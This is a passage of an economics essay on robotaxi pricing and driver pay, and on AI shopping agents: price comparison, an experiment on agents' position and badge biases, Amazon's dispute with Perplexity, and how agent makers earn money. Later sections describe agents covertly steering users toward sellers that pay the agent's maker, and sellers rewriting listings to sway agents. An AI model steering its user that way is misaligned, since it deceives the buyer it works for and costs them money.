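In 2025, Waymo rides cost 31 to 41 percent more than comparable Uber or Lyft rides, according to figures Hall cites from the price-comparison company Obi. University of Maryland researchers said in June 2026 that robotaxi rides still usually cost more than rides with human drivers.

A rider who chooses a $27 Waymo over a $20 Uber can still gain if the privacy or smoother driving is worth more than $7 to them. If the comparison leaves out tips, the real price difference is smaller for people who tip human drivers.

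Passengers probably gained much more from ride-hailing itself than they do from robotaxis. Hall cites an estimate that each dollar spent on UberX, Uber's standard service, gave passengers $1.60 of consumer surplus, or $32 on a $20 ride. Robotaxis add to that gain only for people who prefer them, unless competition also lowers fares.

Like software customers, passengers will get most of the saving from cheaper robotaxis only if several companies compete. A city's only robotaxi company could keep charging about as much as a human-driven ride costs.

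### What has happened to drivers' pay

Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, compared drivers in five metropolitan areas that have robotaxis to drivers nationwide. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in those areas completed 5.3 percent fewer trips an hour than a year earlier, while the national decline was 2.6 percent. The share of their time spent carrying passengers fell by 2.5 percent, and by 2.1 percent nationally. Pay per trip rose in most of these areas, but hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

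These differences are small, and Gridwise says it cannot attribute them to robotaxis. Uber's pricing and the number of other drivers also affect pay. A later Gridwise analysis found that drivers in Los Angeles had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Lower total earnings could come from shorter hours as well as lower hourly pay. In Atlanta, a drivers' union blames Waymo for falling pay, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026).

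Part-time drivers can respond by working elsewhere, which limits their losses but also removes the extra cars that Uber needs at busy times.

### Can Uber keep its commission?

Uber may not need to own robotaxis if it controls access to passengers. A fleet owner would pay for that access because an empty car earns nothing. The most it would pay depends on how many rides it could sell without Uber:

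(fare − running cost) × (1 − rides through own app / rides through Uber)

Suppose the fare is $20, a ride costs $5 to run, and Uber can fill a car 25 times a day.

| Rides a day through the owner's app | Highest commission per Uber ride | Share of fare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.00 | 45% |
| 20 | $3.00 | 15% |
| 24 | $0.60 | 3% |

A new fleet owner without a well-known app would accept a high commission. As the owner's app becomes popular, Uber has less to offer it. This fits Mawakana's account of why Waymo worked with Uber early on and now wants to sell directly. If Waymo can use both apps at once, it can also pay Uber's commission only during the hours when customers from its own app don't keep its cars busy.

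Robotaxis may also lead customers to take more rides. Shen and colleagues studied a ride-hailing platform in Asia that offered both robotaxis and cars with drivers. Some customers requested either kind of car and got whichever was available. The researchers compared customers who got a robotaxi with those who got a driver, before and after that ride. Customers who had tried a robotaxi took 23.2 percent more rides a week on the platform. Their rides from requests that excluded robotaxis also rose, by 10.2 percent.

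Part of the increase came from customers who used several platforms. They took more rides on this one in areas with robotaxis and fewer in areas without them. People who used only this platform also rode more in robotaxi areas, so the increase probably did not all come from rivals. The appeal might fade once robotaxis are familiar, but the result suggests that passengers will go to the platform that has them. That weakens the claim that Uber owns the demand.

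Passengers can easily open another app, which limits Waymo's power as well as Uber's. Waymo is trying to make its best customers more loyal with an invitation-only membership that offers faster matching and 10 percent back in credit (Waymo, 2026). The membership costs $29.99 a month, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*. A member has to spend about $300 a month to recover the fee from the credit alone.

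Uber has the most bargaining power where several robotaxi companies want its passengers. Tesla, Amazon's Zoox, May Mobility and Avride already carry paying passengers in American cities. If their cars are similar, Uber can choose the cheapest and keep a commission close to the maximum. If only one or two companies have good robotaxis, they can demand better terms, as a single owner of the best AI could in the earlier example of a platform without suppliers.

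Uber can also offer human drivers where and when robotaxis aren't available. This helps even passengers who usually take a Waymo, because it limits what Waymo can charge them. Waymo could charge more if so many drivers left that passengers had to wait a long time for one.

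## When AI agents do the shopping

An AI shopping agent does some of the customer's own work, finding and comparing offers, whereas driverless cars replace the people who serve a platform's customers. The buyer still chooses what to ask for and pays for it, but the agent can check every shop each time, skip the advertisements and switch suppliers without having to break a habit.

Platforms earn money from human attention by selling advertisements and by charging sellers for access to buyers who rarely look elsewhere. If a marketplace keeps 15 percent of the price of a $30 item, the seller gets $25.50. If the seller offers the same item for $27 on its own website, the buyer saves $3 and the seller gets $1.50 more. An AI agent would check the seller's website, which few people would do. The marketplace would then keep the sale only if its delivery, refunds and reviews were worth the extra $3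 to the buyer.

### What happens when more buyers compare prices

Hal Varian's 1980 model of sales shows how much prices depend on the share of buyers who compare them. Several sellers offer the same product, which costs them c per unit and is worth v to every buyer. A share λ of buyers find the lowest price, and the rest pick a seller at random.

A seller can always charge v and earn v − c from its share of the buyers who don't compare. It gains from a lower price only if the chance of winning the others makes up for earning less on these. Rivals could easily undercut a predictable price, so sellers keep changing theirs, and every price they use earns the same expected profit as charging v. Averaged over all purchases, the markup is therefore

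(1 − λ) × (v − c)

If buyers will pay up to $30 for software that costs the seller $20 per customer, raising the share of buyers who compare prices from 20 to 80 percent cuts the average markup from $8 to $2. The number of sellers doesn't affect the average markup, but it does affect which buyers pay more.

| Share who compare | Sellers | Average price for those who compare | Average price for the others | Average price overall |
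|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | $27.56 | $28.11 | $28 |
| 80% | 2 | $21.81 | $22.75 | $22 |
| 80% | 10 | $20.81 | $26.74 | $22 |

With two sellers, people without agents gain almost as much as people with them. With ten sellers, each is less likely to be the cheapest, so it more often charges a high price to the buyers who don't compare prices.

If everyone compared prices, the markup would disappear, as it does in the Bertrand paradox. But the model assumes identical products and complete comparisons, and real sellers will try to make their products different and harder to compare.

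### The costs that agents lower and the ones they create

Transaction costs are what economists call the effort of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply. One author, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though the paper presents its views as the authors' own.

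People will probably use agents to make better decisions, or to make similar ones with less effort. An agent that chooses slightly worse than its user would may still be worth having for the effort it saves. The savings should be largest where sellers now profit from buyers' mistakes. For example, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call, and an agent could use their past bills to find the cheapest one.

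Prices for the same product mostly didn't converge after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected them to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. Agents would remove that obstacle. But better search can also raise prices. A buyer who finds exactly the right lamp cares less about the price of other lamps, and an agent that searches by the buyer's taste will find that lamp more often.

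Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. A hotel might list a room at $100 and add a $40 fee on the last page, while its rival lists $125 with everything included. An agent that reads only the listings would pick the more expensive room. Agents could go through each checkout to the last page, but a hotel could then require a login or give its full price only by phone. In Varian's example, if hidden fees kept half of the 80 percent who compare prices from doing so, the average markup would rise from $2 to $6.

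If an agent reveals that its user would pay up to $30, the seller can charge that user $30, even if many other buyers compare prices. Shahidi and colleagues expect some agents to withhold such information as a bargaining tactic.

Making requests easy to send also causes congestion. Suppose a town has 20 plumbers and 100 households that each need one. If each household asks two plumbers for a quote, each plumber writes an average of 10 quotes. If agents ask all 20, each plumber has to write 100 quotes to win the same five jobs. At 10 minutes a quote, the time spent quoting rises from 20 minutes per job to more than three hours, and customers will end up paying for it. Plumbers could use their own agents to write quotes, or charge for them. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where AI-written cover letters can flood employers and make good candidates harder to find.

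### How agents choose

In Varian's model, a buyer who compares prices always takes the lowest one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents actually choose, using a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. The agent saw a screenshot of the page and had to choose a good product for a typical person. For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure how each one affected the agents' choices.

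The table gives the chance that an agent picks a product it would otherwise pick 10 percent of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it. All three chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced the bias, which remained even when they received a plain text list instead of a page.

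These results suggest that advertising could survive when agents do the shopping. The sponsored label lowers a product's chance of being chosen, but sellers can also pay for a place in the top row. If we combine the paper's estimates for the label and the row, and ignore the effect of moving another product down, a product with a 10 percent chance in the bottom row would have about a 25 percent chance as a sponsored product in the top row with Claude, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 11 percent with Gemini.

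The agents put less pressure on prices than Varian's comparers do. A 1 percent price increase on a product with a small market share reduced its sales by 1.6 to 2.2 percent, roughly what studies of human shoppers find. A seller that loses 2 percent of its sales for each 1 percent price increase would still charge about twice its marginal cost. The agents became much more sensitive to price when told to prioritise it, so an agent's effect on prices depends partly on what its user asks for.

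They also made obvious mistakes. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 percent of trials, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. When one product was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time.

Sellers could learn to exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

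All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models in the study made fewer mistakes, so errors may have become rarer since. It is less clear whether the position bias is fading. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller could lose many of its customers overnight when an AI company updates its model. The test also left out product pages and information about the user, both of which could improve an agent's choices.

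### Whose agent, and whom it can talk to

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for the user across many sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent can use the site's data and usually works more smoothly there, but it may steer the user towards products that earn the platform more, or omit cheaper offers from other sites. A user's own agent makes platforms compete, as long as they give it access.

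In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild and colleagues look beyond single agents to the networks that connect them. They distinguish assistant agents, which act for consumers, from service agents, which act for businesses. In an open "web of agents", any assistant could deal with any service agent, much as any browser can open any website. In a closed network, or "agentic walled garden", one company decides which agents may take part. Meta took a step toward a closed network in March 2025, when it gave businesses free service agents that only people on Meta's platforms could use.

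An open network could make some platforms unnecessary, because a traveller's assistant could book directly with a hotel's agent. Rothschild and colleagues still expect buyers to want someone to screen out fraud, settle disputes or sell trip insurance. Because an assistant can easily switch providers, companies could compete hard to offer these services, which would keep their profits low.

Closed networks have advantages too. Their owner can remove fraudulent agents and compensate users for mistakes, while an open network needs many companies and governments to agree on standards for identity and security. But the owner could also charge businesses to reach its users, as app stores do now, which would transfer the platform's power to another company.

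### Why a shop might turn agents away

A platform that lets in outside agents gains sales but loses advertising revenue and influence over what people buy. Suppose a marketplace earns $5 on a purchase through an outside agent, and $8 when the customer shops there directly and sees advertisements. Blocking the agent is more profitable if more than 62.5 percent (5 / 8) of the agent's users then buy directly. While agents are a novelty, most users probably will. If people come to rely on agents, a marketplace that blocks them may lose the sale.

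Amazon has blocked several outside agents while building its own. It excluded two of OpenAI's programs in the file that tells automated visitors which pages they may open, although programs can ignore that file, as eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out. In May 2026 Amazon added an assistant called Alexa for Shopping to its search bar, where it answers some queries by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

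In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Security is a fair concern with any program that can spend a customer's money, but the objection about recommendations is about Amazon losing influence over what customers see.

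Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. Amazon has its own experimental shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers for customers using Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*.

A platform could also charge agents for access. Shahidi and colleagues mention Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites and lets them charge automated visitors for each page. If a page costs a tenth of a cent and an agent opens 200 pages, the search costs 20 cents. That is trivial when buying a washing machine but too much when buying toothpaste, so high fees would limit thorough comparison to expensive goods.

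### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop sending its agents into Amazon's store covertly (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

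In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order and then cancelled it on August 4. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the federal law against hacking applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. The judges therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is only a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

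The ruling covers only the facts before the judges, as Retail Insight Network notes, so a court might rule differently on an agent that visits Amazon from its maker's own servers. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service and block agents by technical means, as it did with Muse.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, saying that Perplexity's own servers contradict what it told the judges. At that point no court had made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law or Amazon's terms.

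### Could agents replace delivery apps?

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a scenario called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It helped push share prices down that week, though Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called it a work of fiction. Part of the scenario concerns what Citrini calls "habitual intermediation", meaning businesses that profit because people keep opening the same app.

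Food delivery is the scenario's main example. By 2027 in the scenario, agents choose only on price and fit, with no preference for any particular app. A competent developer can build a new delivery app in weeks, and the new apps attract drivers by giving them 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee, according to Stocktwits' *DoorDash Moat Under Threat?*. Alap Shah, who co-wrote the scenario, compared the roughly 25 percent of an order that DoorDash, a large American delivery app, takes from restaurants and customers with about 7 percent for an AI app. On a $40 order, that is $10 against $2.80. But Shah's AI app would auction the delivery to drivers separately, so if DoorDash's share also helps to pay its drivers, the gap overstates the saving.

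Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied that the scenario ignores why DoorDash succeeded. He thinks Citrini treats DoorDash as if it merely took a cut from people too weak-willed to change their habits. Thompson says the company created a large benefit for people who wanted restaurant food at home, found new customers for restaurants and gave millions of drivers work. *The fundamental error that doesn't exist* (Betteridge, 2026) quotes this last passage and disputes it.

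Thompson is right that habit alone did not build DoorDash. But a company can create a lot of value and still lose its markup once others can do the same job, as personal computer makers did. So the dispute depends on what a new app would still lack if agents sent it customers.

A new delivery app would not have enough orders to keep drivers busy. Suppose each delivery earns a fee of $6. A large app that gives drivers three deliveries an hour and 75 percent of the fee pays them $13.50 an hour. A new app that passes on 95 percent but offers only two deliveries an hour pays $11.40, so drivers stay with the large one. If drivers can combine orders from many small apps and still make three deliveries an hour, they earn $17.10. Citrini's scenario includes dashboards that let drivers work for several apps at once, and its forecast for delivery depends more on these dashboards than on cheap programming.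 Someone must also arrange for two orders from different apps to travel in the same car, and refund the customer when the food arrives cold. A new company that did this well for every small app might end up with much of DoorDash's power.

In the scenario, agents also avoid the 2 to 3 percent that merchants pay on card payments, as Fortune (2026) reports. That looks harder, because even if enough shops accepted a cheaper payment method, cardholders might not want to give up refunds and rewards.

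### When sellers pay the agent's maker

A company that offers a free AI agent has to earn money some other way. Human agents, such as estate agents, often take a percentage of the sale. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to hold down the price of AI agents because software is easy to copy. They think many could be free and supported by advertising, like search engines. Rothschild and colleagues consider some form of paid ranking very likely wherever a few companies control how agents find each other. According to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, it was still unclear in September 2026 how money would pass between agents and shops.

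How an agent's maker earns money can matter more to the buyer than how well the agent searches. In the next example, several sellers offer the same item, which costs them $20 and is worth $30 to the buyer. The sellers compete for sales through the agent, which costs almost nothing to run.

| How the maker earns money | Price of the item | Maker's income per purchase | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
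| The user pays $1 per purchase | $20.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| Every seller pays a 5% commission | $21.05 | $1.05 | $8.95 |
| The highest bidder gets the sale, and the user could find a $20 offer with $3 worth of effort | $23.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| The highest bidder gets the sale, and the user never checks | $30.00 | $10.00 | $0 |

A commission does little harm if every seller pays the same rate and the agent still picks the cheapest offer. If rates differ, the agent's maker has a reason to recommend whichever seller pays most. When the maker sells the recommendation, sellers compete to please the maker instead of the buyer, and the maker collects the whole markup through their bids. Sellers make no profit in any of the four cases, and the agent takes the position a marketplace used to hold.

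Users can protect themselves by asking a second agent. If doing so takes effort worth 10 cents to them instead of $3, and the second agent doesn't sell its recommendations, the first can't steer them to a price above $20.10. But an agent that has stored years of its user's preferences is harder to replace. Users also can't easily tell a paid recommendation from one caused by a position bias like those in the experiments. Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent testers publish how each agent responds to factors such as a product's position, price and badges, which would make hidden steering easier to spot.

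Even an agent that sells its recommendations could leave buyers better off than they were before. In Varian's example, when only 20 percent of buyers compared prices, the average buyer paid $28 and gained $2. A buyer using such an agent would gain less than $2 only if finding a $20 offer on their own would take more than $8 worth of effort.
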